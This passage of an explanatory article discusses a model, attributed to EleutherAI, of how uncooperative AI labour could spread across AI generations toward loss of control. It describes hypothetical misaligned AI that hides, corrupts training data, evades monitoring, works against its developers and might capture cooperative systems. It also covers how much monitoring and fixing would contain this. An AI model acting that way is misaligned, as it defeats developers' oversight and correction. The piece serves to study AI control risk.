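The central result is very sensitive to k. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a simplified guide to the model, warns that small changes turn the central run into a full takeover. Solving the equations with the other central values unchanged shows that k = 1.04 is enough. A larger uncooperative share lowers the corrected fraction, which raises the share again, and at k = 1.04 this feedback no longer stops. A 4% advantage would have very little effect through compounding alone, since even at k = 1.05 a 0.1% share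 needs 114 doublings to reach half.

### Other runs and what keeps the share low

EleutherAI also ran the model many times with randomly chosen values for seven uncertain quantities. In 35% of runs, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in the long run. EleutherAI treats anything higher as high-risk, though it admits the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In about 12% of the high-risk runs, the share settled between 10% and 20%.

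Among the runs that ended above 20%, the median run passed 20% about 1.4 years after AI labour equalled human labour. The fastest quarter did so within about five months, and the slowest quarter took more than three years. These times are based on the assumption that AI labour keeps doubling every five months.

The 35% figure depends heavily on the range for k. EleutherAI has no firm view on which pool propagates better, but it draws k uniformly from 0.85 to 1.35, so seven draws in ten favour the uncooperative pool. A range centred on 1 would presumably leave more runs below 10%.

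Any one of the following changes would keep the central run under 10%.

| What changes | Central value | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI labour | 6.2% | below about 3% |
| Relative propagation rate, k | 1 | below about 0.7 |
| Monitoring effort | current level | about three times as much |
| Speed of fixing known problems | halved in four months | about six times as fast |

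Fixing problems faster can't by itself bring the share much below 8%, because developers can't fix problems they haven't found. EleutherAI takes the monitoring result as a rough sign that investment in safety should triple.

Leakage might also change suddenly. EleutherAI compares its model with *AI 2027*, in which one generation of AI is honest only about things its training can check, and the next works against its developers. EleutherAI represents this change as a jump in leakage to 90%. The uncooperative share then rises from about 25% when AI labour is ten times human labour to nearly 100% when it is a hundred times human labour. That tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings, far too few for a modest growth advantage to have such an effect. Holding the share to just over 10% at this leakage rate would take a 30-fold increase in both monitoring productivity and the speed of fixing.

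### Whether k is above or below 1

EleutherAI chooses k = 1 for two reasons. Each generation of AI inherits much of its training process from the one before, so both cooperative and uncooperative behaviour tend to persist. Also, if the strategy-stealing assumption holds, cooperative labour can copy any method of propagation that works well. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, whom EleutherAI cites, argues instead that uncooperative AI systems will probably propagate better. In practice, uncooperative systems get less help from people and have to hide, but corrupting a little training data may take far fewer resources than producing AI labour honestly.

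*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a way for aligned AI systems to outcompete self-directed ones, even if the aligned systems normally reproduce more slowly. Aligned systems use some of their resources to serve people, while self-directed ones use everything to copy themselves. But copies of one AI system often share the same weights and computers, so one failure can hit many of them at once. If people mainly restore the systems that have helped them, alignment works like insurance, and natural selection can favour it.

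Suppose uncooperative labour has k = 1.1, and a failure destroys half of it, while people restore all the cooperative labour that was lost. The uncooperative pool then needs 5.7 doublings of AI labour, or almost two and a half years at five months each, to regain its relative size. If such failures happened more often than that, it would lose share over time despite propagating faster.

Lo and Zhao don't expect this protection to be permanent. It requires people to identify the aligned systems accurately, and it fades as AI systems learn to restore themselves or become too numerous for people to help. People may also stop helping to select aligned AI, since everyone benefits from it whether or not they took part. A measurement of k taken while AI still depends on people could therefore be too low for later years.

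Even an accurate average value of k could hide growth in the uncooperative pool. Suppose the pool starts at 0.1% of AI labour and consists of two equal groups, one with k = 0.8 and the other with k = 1.2. The average is 1, which suggests no growth. But the slower group's share shrinks toward zero, and with no leakage or correction the faster group reaches half of all AI labour after about 32 doublings. EleutherAI acknowledges that a single constant k misses this effect and suggests dividing each pool into several groups.

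### How far to trust the results

In a companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, Johnston writes that he is least satisfied with how the model handles leakage and propagation. He has some data on leakage today but only weak arguments about how it will change. The evidence on propagation is that almost no misbehaviour currently spreads itself to later systems. He expects that to change but can't say by how much. He puts little weight on the model's results as predictions because they are so sensitive to both quantities.

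EleutherAI's central run nevertheless treats all of today's misbehaviour as if it could propagate itself, which is a crude allowance for the future. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself, the uncooperative share ends up at around 1.5% instead of 25%. This assumption affects the result more than most of the changes in the table.

The model is least reliable when the uncooperative share is high. It may understate that share's growth because it assumes that uncooperative labour only reproduces and avoids detection, although a large pool might attack or capture cooperative systems. It also assumes that cooperative labour never runs out of capacity to correct misbehaviour. The model may instead overstate the growth because it ignores the possibility that developers would notice the problem and move resources from expansion to safety. EleutherAI regards the model as valid only while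 cooperative labour is much the larger pool, so the 25% figure means little more than that the uncooperative share passes 10% if nobody changes course.

The model also simplifies by holding rates constant. When EleutherAI let leakage and propagation vary over time, the fraction of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on how large and extreme the swings were. Good periods did little to offset bad ones, because a temporary rise in uncooperative labour can become permanent if it weakens correction enough.
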